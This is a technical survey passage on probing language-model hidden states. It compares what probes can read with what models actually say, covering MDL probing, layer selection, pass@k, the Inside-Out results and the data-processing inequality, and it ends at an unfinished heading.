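A probe can have low selectivity because of the representation it reads. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting the model scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, although a different check had suggested the opposite. The control is based on the assumption that a representation cannot encode the random task, but a hidden state that clearly identifies its word makes any word-by-word rule easy to learn. A high control score therefore partly measures how well the state preserves the word.

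In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort a probe needs to predict labels from hidden states by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels. A sender has both the hidden states and the labels, and a receiver has only the hidden states. In the "online" version, the sender transmits the first small batch of labels without compression. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that batch and use it to compress the next, retraining on all the labels sent so far before each new batch. Each compressed label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the current probe gives it.

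Suppose we train a probe on each of two representations to predict 100 yes-or-no labels, and both probes end up giving a probability of 0.9 to every true label. Each label takes 1 bit to encode before the probe reaches 0.9, and 0.152 bits afterwards. If the first probe reaches 0.9 after 10 labels, the total is 10 + 90 × 0.152, or about 24 bits. If the second needs 50 labels, the total is about 58 bits. The information is much easier to find in the first representation, even though both probes end with the same accuracy.

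Voita and Titov applied this to the same part-of-speech tasks on ELMo. Accuracy is in percent and code length in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but it needed far more bits to learn the random tags. On HalluQA, the classifier scored about 0.87 at every checkpoint from the second SFT epoch to the end of PPO. Code length could show whether the training in between still made the answers easier to read from the hidden states, in which case the same classifier would need fewer examples to reach that score.

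Training a probe differently can reverse a finding. Subhnil and colleagues compared two kinds of wrong reasoning. In the first, one step put the right answer out of reach. In the second, a fresh attempt from any point they checked could still have succeeded. In the larger model, a probe trained on final answers scored the first kind higher in 76% of random pairs. A second probe read the same hidden states but was trained on how often fresh attempts succeeded, and it scored the first kind higher in only 40%. The probes also differed in other ways, so the training labels may not fully explain the reversal.

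None of these checks shows that the model uses what the probe finds. Suppose the hidden state in the toy model from the first section had a third number that is 1 whenever "yes" is correct, and every vector in the output layer had a 0 in that place. A probe could read the answer perfectly from that number, but the number would never affect the output. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore includes use as one of four requirements for calling a hidden state belief-like, alongside accuracy, coherence and uniformity. Testing for use means changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes. Without such a test, an expression gap might consist of information that the model never uses when it answers, and it would be misleading to call that a failure of expression.

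### Which layer to read

In the 33-billion-parameter Baichuan model, the layer with the highest hidden-state accuracy changed during pretraining. At 700 billion tokens, accuracy on ARC-Challenge peaked at layer 26 of 60 and fell in later layers. By 1.5 trillion tokens, it stayed high throughout the last 30 layers. Yan and colleagues call the early shape a bell curve and the later one a plateau. Comparing both checkpoints at layer 26, the best layer early on, or at the last layer, which works well only later, would distort the estimate of how much pretraining added. It is safer to choose the layer for each checkpoint on development questions and report accuracy for every layer.

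They found plateaus in other models too. In Llama 2 and Baichuan 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the plateau took up between 53% and 58% of the layers, compared with 22.5% in Phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft. These figures are best treated as rough estimates, because they don't explain how they decided where a plateau begins, and 22.5% of Phi-2's 32 layers is 7.2, which isn't a whole number of layers.

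Later work has not settled on one best layer. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the truth of a statement is easiest to read from the middle layers of small models, and a classifier on layer 12 of Llama 3 8B reached 94% on clear-cut statements. Linear classifiers do worse on later layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost the reverse pattern for token identity, which is easiest to read in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle, then partly recovers before fading again near the end.

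Which layer appears to hold a property depends on the method as well as the property, so claims about "the layer where the model stores the answer" deserve suspicion. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. To address this, *Where meaning lives* (2026) fits a separate regression for every combination of word-meaning feature, model, layer and way of extracting the vector, and reports selectivity by layer as well as fit. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites evidence that some published layer effects came from token position and training dynamics.

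### Why neighbouring layers look alike

Yan and colleagues explain the plateau by the way most current models add up their layers. In *pre-layer normalisation*, each block receives a copy of the hidden state scaled to a standard length, and the model adds the block's update to the unscaled original. Writing h for the hidden state, f for the combined update of one layer and LN for the normalisation,

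h(L+1) = h(L) + f(LN(h(L)))

If the layers' updates are independent, average to zero, and have the same typical length s, then the length of the hidden state grows as s√L over L layers, ignoring the starting vector. This is because its squared length is the sum of the L squared update lengths, plus cross terms that average to zero, which gives Ls². Yan and colleagues report this growth in both Baichuan models and in LLaMA-7B.

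The cosine between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. The dot product of h(L) and h(L+1) is about Ls², because the new update is unrelated to what came before. The cosine is then

Ls² / (s√L × s√(L+1)) = √(L/(L+1))

which is 0.894 at L = 4 and 0.988 at L = 40. The angle between neighbours shrinks from 27 degrees to 9. Late layers therefore receive almost the same normalised input as the layer before. Yan and colleagues argue that the training signals reaching them are almost the same too, so the layers end up doing similar work.

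Under the same assumption, similarity falls substantially over longer distances. The cosine between the states at layers L and M, with M larger, is √(L/M), so for layers L and 2L it is only 0.707, an angle of 45 degrees. The plateau in the larger Baichuan model spans such a doubling, from layer 30 to layer 60, so updates added within it would contribute half of the squared length of the final state. Similarity between neighbouring layers therefore does not show that the plateau's thirty layers are redundant.

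If the layers' updates were strictly independent, accuracy would fall in later layers rather than plateau. Suppose the model has written the answer along one direction by layer 30, strongly enough for a linear reader to be right 93% of the time. If the next 30 layers each add as much unrelated variation as the earlier ones did, the noise along that direction grows by a factor of √2 and accuracy falls to about 85%. For accuracy to stay level, later layers must either leave that direction mostly unchanged or reinforce it. Each update also depends on the state it is added to, so updates cannot be strictly independent.

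Gahtan and colleagues tested the assumption on 16 language models. Their measure, effective depth, runs from 1, when every layer's states have the same similarity structure, to the number of layers, when those structures have nothing in common. In a model with L layers, unrelated updates of equal size would give an effective depth of 2L/(L+1), or 1.95 for 40 layers. Fifteen of the 16 models scored below this value for their depth, most of them by 20% to 44%, and the other did too once the researchers controlled for outlier vectors. So the states in real models are more alike across layers than they would be if the updates were unrelated, largely because the updates are correlated. The researchers warn against concluding that the layers go unused, because adding updates to a running total is enough to keep effective depth below 2, even when every layer contributes something new.

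Deleting layers tests redundancy more directly. Yan and colleagues removed layer 23 from the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan model and connected the layers on either side. Accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, fell from 0.5416 to 0.5398, and accuracy on its Chinese counterpart, CMMLU, fell from 0.5707 to 0.5659. One layer in the plateau was nearly dispensable for these tests, but this doesn't show what removing seventeen would do. Gahtan and colleagues cite work by Gromov and colleagues (2024) that removed up to half of a model's layers with little loss. Much larger cuts may therefore be possible, but that has to be measured for each model and can't be inferred from the cosines.

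The deletion also lowered the scores of all four answer letters. Yan and colleagues suggest that plateau layers strengthen a prediction that earlier layers have already made. If so, a multiple-choice test would miss much of the damage, because it compares the four letters only with each other. In free text, every other token competes too, as when "the" beat "yes" in the toy model.

Pre-layer normalisation seems to make late layers less useful. In *SiameseNorm* (2026), removing a single layer hurts a standard pre-norm model less than one that also normalises its main hidden state at intervals. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 400 million parameters with different depths and widths. Going from 16 layers to 32, with narrower layers to keep the size constant, slightly raised a standard pre-norm model's loss on held-out text, from 2.759 to 2.782. The same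 change lowered the loss of a design with several parallel residual streams from 2.729 to 2.699, although this design showed no such clear benefit at 1.6 billion parameters.

Researchers disagree about the role of the growing norm. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) attributes weak late layers to it, because later layers need larger updates to turn the hidden state by the same angle. *LayerRoPE* (2026) treats the growth as a learned encoding of depth in the network. On either account, the norm varies with depth for reasons unrelated to the answer, so anyone training one probe on several layers should normalise the hidden states first.

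## Measuring what the model can say

A model's output accuracy can vary widely even when its weights are fixed, depending on the prompt, how the experimenter turns probabilities into an answer, and how many attempts count. These choices affect the expression gap as much as the choice of probe does.

### One set of probabilities, several answers

Suppose a model is asked "Which city hosted the 1924 Summer Olympics?" It gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4 and "New" 0.6 as the first token of its answer. After "New", it gives "York" 0.55 and "Delhi" 0.45. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so "Paris" has 0.40, "New York" 0.33 and "New Delhi" 0.27.

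Greedy decoding starts with "New", the most probable first token, and ends up at "New York". Ranking whole answers by likelihood picks "Paris", which is correct. Many experimenters normalise for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that longer answers aren't penalised for having more tokens. That gives "New York" a score of 0.57 and ranks it first again. Sampling produces "Paris" 40% of the time. Each method is a reasonable way to find out what the model says, but they give different results for whether it gets this question right.

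Another method is to show the model a candidate answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies. Researchers call the result P(True), whatever the exact wording. *Inside-Out* labels the options A for correct and B for incorrect, and applies the softmax to those two letters alone, so no other token can outrank them the way "the" outranked "yes" in the toy model from the first section. P(True) depends on the output layer, but it doesn't appear in the model's text.

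A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the question. Yan and colleagues used two examples that label the choices with letters, while their standard template numbers them from 1 to 4, so the few-shot test changed the format as well as adding examples. They also tried adding a line that told the model to think step by step, take a deep breath and remember that the task was very important for human society. This line helped less than the examples did, perhaps because the template still included an instruction to choose one answer directly.

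Letting a model decline to answer can also have a large effect on its measured accuracy. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models on factual questions, first allowing them to reply "unsure" and then blocking the tokens for that reply. On questions about the most popular entities in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, blocking "unsure" raised accuracy from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B and from 16.0% to 18.3% for Llama 2 70B. The newer model scored higher than the older one only when they couldn't decline. Accuracy doesn't show that blocking "unsure" also leads models to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have declined.

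### Repeated sampling

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, the experimenter draws n samples per question, with n at least as large as k, counts the number c that are correct, and averages this quantity over the questions:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, so the fraction is the share of those groups that contain no correct answer. With ten samples, two of them correct, there are 252 groups of five, and 56 contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ instead gives 0.67. This method gives estimates that are too low on average, because the curve flattens as p rises.

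*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) credits this estimator to the paper on Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, and points out that it assumes independent samples. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) notes that experimenters usually set n equal to k to save computation. The formula then gives 1 if any sample is correct and 0 otherwise. This estimate is still unbiased but noisier. Yan and colleagues used this version, with eight samples.

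Pass@k works well for code, because a wrong program rarely passes a good set of tests by luck. On a four-choice question, a random guesser is right a quarter of the time. The chance that it is right at least once in eight tries is

1 − 0.75⁸ = 0.90

The hidden-state accuracies that Yan and colleagues list after SFT and PPO range from about 73% to 93%. On every benchmark except ARC-Easy, random guessing with eight tries would score higher than all of them. Where the model's eight-sample accuracy matched its hidden-state accuracy, the match was therefore very weak evidence that the hidden states set an upper bound. Allowing eight picks in the hidden-state test would have been meaningless, since four different picks already cover every choice.

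*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) rescales accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, which is one way to compare tests with different chance levels. With four choices, a hidden-state accuracy of 77% becomes 0.69, but an eight-sample accuracy of 77% becomes −1.3, which is worse than guessing.

A model can score lower than a random guesser if it keeps repeating the same wrong answer. If it gives one wrong choice a probability of 0.7 and the other three choices 0.1 each, the right answer appears at least once in eight samples only 57% of the time. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2, the value used in the Baichuan study, increases this to 65%. The score depends on how varied the answers are as well as on what the model has learned. Scoring only the most common of the eight answers would have been a better test, because a random guesser would still have scored 25%.

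Even on open-ended problems, a high pass@k score at large k can reflect luck, because more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to produce a correct solution. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 for this reason. This matters when comparing base models with models trained with reinforcement learning, because those comparisons often rely on pass@k.

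Tao and colleagues propose a related measure, Hits@k, which checks whether the answer is among the k most probable tokens, without sampling. For Llama 3 8B on DBpedia, it rises from 17.2% at k = 1 to 57.9% at k = 5, and they conclude that the model stores far more knowledge than it outputs. But they count a token as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer, so "the" would match "Netherlands". The measure looks generous even at k = 1. Greedy decoding outputs the same token that Hits@1 examines, yet the model's greedy accuracy was between 5.1% and 9.8%, depending on how popular the entities were. A useful baseline would be how often the same tokens match the answer to a different question.

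### Scoring the same answers from inside and outside

*Inside-Out* makes a fairer comparison, because it scores the same candidate answers using hidden states and using output probabilities. For each question, it pairs every right answer with every wrong one and defines

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

Random scores would give a K of about 0.5. A stricter measure, K\*, is 1 if K is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 if any wrong answer scores at least as high as a right one. The full definition averages K over different phrasings of a question, but the researchers used one phrasing to save computation.

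The researchers tested the post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. They chose these because each has one answer that is hard to guess. For every question, they collected the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1, and a separate language model graded each answer against the reference. They added the reference answer by hand when the tested model hadn't produced it, which happened for 64% of questions.

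The output-based scores were likelihood, length-normalised likelihood and P(True). The hidden-state score came from a logistic regression probe applied to the model's hidden state after the question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model at a temperature of 2, so that the probe would not merely learn whether the model knew the topic. They chose the layer on separate development questions, which avoids the inflation in the Baichuan study.

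One of the test questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are Gemma's scores:

| Candidate | Correct | Likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
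| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **0.375** | **0.625** | **1** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Likelihood scores the right answer higher in three of them, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the 1,000 samples. K measures only whether the scores are in the right order, so it doesn't reflect that the probe's scores are all below 0.5, and that a cutoff there would label both correct answers wrong.

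The probe had a higher K than every output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. These are relative differences, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. P(True) was always the best output-based score, and Llama's gap was small largely because its P(True) did well. Llama's gap would have been much larger if the researchers had compared the probe only with likelihood.

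### Answers that never appear

For 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. For 9% of all questions, no sample was correct but the probe ranked the hand-added reference answer above every wrong candidate. This share fell to 7.2% when the count also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 0.01.

The drop is puzzling because the extra condition should have excluded almost nothing. An answer with a probability of 0.01 would be missing from 1,000 independent samples only about four times in 100,000. One possible explanation is that some reference answers are the beginnings of longer answers. A short name can have a high probability as a string of tokens even if the model nearly always continues past it. The paper doesn't discuss this, and 7.2% is the safer figure to quote.

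The researchers also tested whether using the probe to choose among the samples would improve the model's answers. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the three models.

| Answer chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random sample | 13.3 |
| Greedy answer | 21.2 |
| Most common sample | 22.0 |
| Highest likelihood | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the reference added | 32.0 |
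| Any correct sample, if there is one | 44.3 |

Choosing with the probe raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, a small gain for generating 1,000 samples. The rise to 32.0% can't be achieved in practice because it requires someone to supply the answer. A random sample was eight points less accurate than the greedy answer, which suggests how much output accuracy the Baichuan study could have lost by sampling at an even higher temperature.

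The last row is in effect pass@k with 1,000 attempts. It is higher than the probe's accuracy, even when the reference answer was among the candidates, so with enough attempts output accuracy can exceed hidden-state accuracy as measured by this probe. The researchers suggest that some of the correct samples were guesses.

### Does adding the reference answer favour the probe?

Adding the reference answer by hand puts likelihood at a disadvantage. An answer that didn't appear in 1,000 samples almost always has a tiny probability, so likelihood can't rank it first. When the reference was added, the average K\* for likelihood fell in seven of the 12 combinations of model and question type and rose in none, while the average for the probe rose in all 12. This shows that the probe isn't simply reading likelihood from the hidden states, but it doesn't show what else the probe might be using.

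One possibility is that the probe learned to favour names written the way the database writes them. Every right answer in its training data matched the reference wording exactly, while the wrong answers were sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce stranger text. An added reference answer always has the database's style, but the model's own guesses may not. The researchers do not report a control for this. One would be to add the reference answer from a different question of the same type, such as the name of someone else's husband, and check how often the probe ranks it first.

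Some of their results count against this explanation. P(True) judges an answer without having to produce it, so it can also rank an added answer first, yet the probe beat it in every setting. Luck is unlikely to explain the 9% either. The reported figures for the marriage questions imply more than 200 different candidates per question on average, so random scores would rarely put the right one first. The probe also beat likelihood, by 23.7% to 22.3%, when it chose only among the model's own samples. That comparison is weaker evidence because it leaves out P(True), the strongest output-based score.

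There is fairly good evidence that these models' hidden states hold information missing from their ordinary answers. The size of the gap is less certain, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and P(True) used none.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test in which the experimenter gives the model only the first token of the right answer and the model has to produce the rest, so no probe is needed. As a control, the experimenter also tries the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were equally probable beforehand. If the correct first token helps more than the wrong ones do, the model must have had some information about the answer.

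The prompt may also have made some answers harder for the models to produce. *Inside-Out* told them to reply with only the name, which left no room for reasoning. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that letting them reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. A fact that never appears in 1,000 short answers may therefore still appear after written reasoning. If the models were allowed to reason, a fair comparison would also have to probe the hidden states from that reasoning.

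### How much of the gap comes from extra training?

*Structured but Silent* makes the difference in training easier to examine. The probes and the models gave each user request three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing beyond a lookup, and whether it changes something in the world. "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs outside information but no processing, and changes nothing. An answer counts as correct only if all three labels are right, so random guessing would score 12.5%.

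On 920 test requests, the Llama 3.1 8B probes scored 94.02%, and the model's own answers scored 68.04%. The probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the model had the written definitions and four examples in its prompt. The researchers also trained three classifiers on the same 1,600 requests without using the tested models' hidden states. Two counted words and fragments of text, and the third used a separate text-embedding model. The best of the three gives a rough estimate of how well a classifier can do with the labels alone.

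| Model | Probe | Best text-only classifier | Model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02 | 85.98 | 68.04 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.50 | 85.98 | 59.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.78 | 85.98 | 69.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.50 | 85.98 | 54.35 |

For Llama, the text-only classifier closes about 18 of the 26 points between the model's words and the probe, or 69% of the gap. For the other models, the share ranges from 65% for Gemma to 83% for Mistral. This division of the gap is approximate, because a text classifier and a probe may learn different things from the same labels. But a simple classifier trained on 1,600 examples can close most of the gap without access to the model's internal representations.

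The results for the separate labels support the same conclusion. Llama's answers were 98.04% accurate on whether a request changes something in the world, compared with 99.24% for the probe. This label follows a simple rule based on the verb, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user will probably book one. The gap was 18.5 points on whether a request needs outside information. The conventions for that label are less obvious. For example, a request counts as needing outside information whenever the answer could change over time, even if the model might have learned it in training. Four examples may not be enough to teach such conventions.

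The hidden states do seem to add information beyond the surface wording. On 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already gives the number asked for, the Llama probe scored 60.45% and the best text-only classifier 38.64%. The researchers don't report how well the model's own words did on these requests, so this result doesn't measure the expression gap.

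The researchers acknowledge that the probes and the prompts had different access to the model, and that other prompts or training might bring out the same labels. A closer comparison would use the same labelled data for the probes and the model's answers. The experimenter could fine-tune a copy of the model on the 1,600 requests to state the labels, then compare its answers with those of the original probes. A simpler version would keep the weights fixed and use the labelled requests only to adjust the cut-off between the model's scores for the two possible values of each label. If this adjustment closed much of the gap, it would show that the model's scores already reflected the distinction and that the original cut-off was in the wrong place.

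## Testing whether the hidden state caps the output

An expression gap means that a probe reading the model's hidden states did better than the model's words. Saying that the hidden states cap the output is a stronger claim, because it means the words could not have done better than the hidden states.

### The data-processing inequality

One kind of cap needs no experiment. If B depends on A, and C depends on A only through B, then C cannot carry more information about A than B does. This theorem is called the data-processing inequality. A language model chooses its next token from the last hidden state alone, so

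I(next token; right answer) ≤ I(last hidden state; right answer) ≤ I(prompt; right answer)

where I is total information, with no restriction on who reads it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives this chain for language models. It also holds when the model samples its tokens, because the random draw is independent of the right answer.

The second step loses essentially no information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts lead to different last-token hidden states, and that training preserves this property. The hidden state therefore determines the prompt, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) treats the remaining problem as how to compute the prompt efficiently. A reader with unlimited computing power and an answer key could recover the question from the state and look up the answer.

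The inequality therefore can't explain the Baichuan results. For questions with one right answer each, it sets a ceiling of 100% at every checkpoint, yet training raised hidden-state accuracy far above chance. The total information was there from the start, so training must have increased the usable information, meaning what a simple reader can extract.

Restricting the reader gives a more meaningful limit, but the guarantee then covers only the last hidden state. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) works this out for questions with a one-word answer. The margin is the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO", and a model restricted to those two words says "YES" whenever the margin is positive. Because the margin is computed from the last hidden state and the word is chosen from the margin, the best possible prediction of the right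 answer cannot improve at either step.

They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time. Its margin still ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one in 88.7% of pairs, and a linear probe did so in 96.4%. All three measurements used the same prompt, so differences in the task cannot explain the gap. But the probe read layer 18 rather than the last layer, so the inequality still does not guarantee that the probe will beat the margin.

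### Why the guarantee does not cover the Baichuan tests

Yan and colleagues took the best accuracy over all layers, which often came from a middle one. At a middle layer, the bottleneck is the whole set of hidden states, one for each token in the prompt, so the last token's state alone doesn't cap the output. Suppose a prompt says that a red box holds a coin and a blue box holds something else, then asks what is in the red one. At layer 20, the last token's state might represent only that the question is about the red box. An attention block at layer 21 could then bring in "coin" from an earlier position. A linear probe for the answer on the last token's layer-20 state would fail, even though the model would answer correctly.

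The Baichuan study also used different prompts for its two measurements. No information passes between the separate runs, so either measurement can be higher without violating the inequality.

A model's performance on one prompt can be a poor guide to its performance on another. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models that accept both images and text a grid of cards and asked them to select a set of items that met limits on cost, weight and compatibility. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question about the individual cards correctly on 362 of 400 eight-card grids, but chose a valid combination on only 5.8% of those grids. Dai and colleagues point out that the two kinds of prompt trigger separate computations, so the correct answers about single cards don't show that the model represented those facts while making its selection.

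Finally, a probe may extract less than the model uses. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) used probes to predict which of five ingredients a version of Llama 3.1 8B would leave out of a recipe. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, while the model's own statement of what it would use was right 87.8% of the time. A baseline that always guessed each ingredient's usual status was right 77.4% of the time.

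The four-point lead is weak evidence on its own, because it rests on 500 predictions and is smaller than two standard errors even if the predictions are treated as independent. The model also wrote out a list, while the probe read a single hidden state from before the writing began. The final-layer linear probe's score of 68.4% is a clearer reason for caution, since it is nine points below the baseline of guessing the usual status. A linear probe can always match that baseline by ignoring the hidden state, so the low score probably reflects overfitting and shouldn't be treated as a limit on what the model can say.

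### Comparing the two measures question by question

The Baichuan study's main evidence for a link between hidden states and words is a test of independence. On CommonSenseQA after PPO, the model's written answers were correct on 66.75% of questions and the hidden-state test was correct on 77.23%. If the two were independent, both would be right or both wrong on 59.2% of questions. The observed figure was 68.14%, and Yan and colleagues put the probability of such a result under independence at less than 0.01%.

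This is good evidence of an association, but a strict cap predicts something more specific: the words should never be right when the hidden-state test is wrong. Yan and colleagues did not publish that count, but their three rates determine it. The share of questions that both methods get right is

(words + hidden state + agreement − 1) / 2 = (0.6675 + 0.7723 + 0.6814 − 1) / 2 = 0.561

and the other shares follow by subtraction. The same arithmetic gives these percentages for the four benchmarks without suspect entries, all after PPO.

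| Benchmark | Both right | Words only | Hidden state only | Neither | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5 | 7.7 | 12.1 | 9.7 | 0.37 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.9 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 0.40 |
| CommonSenseQA | 56.1 | 10.7 | 21.2 | 12.1 | 0.22 |
| OpenBookQA | 51.5 | 10.0 | 21.7 | 16.8 | 0.29 |

These figures are approximate. For example, the first CommonSenseQA share works out to 684.5 of 1,221 questions. The last column is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

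If the hidden state strictly capped the output, the "words only" column would contain zeros, and agreement on CommonSenseQA would have been 89.5%. Instead, the model's words were right on about 130 questions that the hidden-state test got wrong. Lucky guesses cannot account for all of them, because the words were right 47% of the time when the hidden-state test failed, compared with 25% for a blind guess among four choices.

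So hidden-state accuracy, as measured by Algorithm 1, does not cap the output on single questions. A better method of reading the states might still show that the information in them does. Algorithm 1 picks only one choice per question, so it ignores cases where the right answer came a close second.

The association itself may also come largely from question difficulty and have little to do with information passing from states to words. Two unrelated models would tend to fail on the same hard questions. Comparing Baichuan's hidden-state results with another model's words would test this. If kappa were still about 0.22, shared difficulty would be enough to explain the association.

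The results fit the average cap better, since output accuracy is lower than hidden-state accuracy on all four benchmarks. The only exception in the printed figures is RACE at the fourth SFT epoch, where output accuracy is higher, probably because of the misprint.

Studies that examine only a model's mistakes cannot test whether the hidden state caps the output, because they leave out any trials where the model answered correctly but a probe could not find the answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer found the right value on 73.9% of trials where the model had chosen a wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance. This is strong evidence that the answer can be readable in the hidden state when the output is wrong, but the analysis excludes the trials that the model got right.

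### Written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, each new token gives it another pass through all its layers, and later positions can attend to the results. The data-processing inequality still applies to the state that produces the final answer, but a probe at the end of the question doesn't measure that state.

Reasoning can help a model without creating information about the answer. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general point that extra computation can make information easier to access without adding to what the complete inputs contain. For example, a model may need to write down partial products before it can state the result of a multiplication.

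*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) gives a formula for one limit on single-pass accuracy. If the answer has β bits of uncertainty given the question and context, and the model's output has a capacity of C bits, accuracy is at most (C + 1)/β. For example, if β is 20 and C is 9, accuracy is at most 50%. A longer output can raise C. However, the bound concerns the capacity of the output, not the hidden state, and it sets no limit when the question and context fully determine the answer, because β is then zero.

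Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, provide the most direct measurements. Their synthetic puzzles require the model to follow a chain of rules or conditions to one of several candidate answers. Qwen3.5-4B was right on 98.7% of 1,040 attempts after writing out its reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted the eventual answer only 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% for chance.

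Using larger probes did not help. The researchers trained four probes of increasing size, the largest with 6.3 million parameters, on hidden states averaged over the lines of the puzzle. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 30.0% to 95.9%, but accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, so the larger probes had only memorised more. Some other probe might still succeed, but the model's output accuracy after reasoning was far higher than the accuracy these probes reached on new puzzles using hidden states from before the reasoning.

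Llama 3.1 8B allows a comparison that doesn't depend on probes. It scored 17.8% on the puzzles when it answered directly, again at chance, and 51.1% when it reasoned first. A cap estimated from its direct answers would have been 33 points too low.

Probing a model during its reasoning raises another problem, because a probe that finds the final answer just before the model writes it may simply be reading the next word. In Qwen3.5-4B, probes for the final answer were still at chance halfway through the text. They identified it 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before its first mention in the conclusion, and 85.7% of the time one token before. To check whether they were reading the next word, Han and colleagues looked at positions just before the model named a wrong candidate. One probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, while another, trained to find the final answer in the same states,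 was right 22.1% of the time.

The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned through multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Probes could decode its final answer more easily than the option it was about to mention. Before the model had mentioned any option letter, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 40 points. The model, task, positions and probe all changed between the two experiments, so Han and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the reversal. Reasoning may contribute much less when the model can recognise the answer early.

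The state at the end of a question can also predict success without containing the solution. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on that state in four reasoning models. Before any reasoning began, the classifiers predicted with about 97% to 99% accuracy whether the model would solve a mathematics problem. Zhang and colleagues caution that part of this signal may be question difficulty. A classifier could do well by recognising hard problems, so its accuracy is weak evidence about whether the state limits the answer.

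Moving hidden states from one run to another tests more directly whether reasoning produces useful hidden states. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes copying the hidden state of one token in the written reasoning into a run that asks for a direct answer to the same problem. The copied state replaces the last-position state at the same layer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, an average of 17% of these substitutions recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

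In the first of these studies, states from verbs and names of things more often led the model to reason its way to a solution, while states from numbers and other mathematical tokens tended to produce short replies. Some substitutions may therefore have worked by making the model start reasoning in the direct-answer run, so a successful substitution does not prove that the state contained the answer.

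### Steering towards answers that probes cannot find

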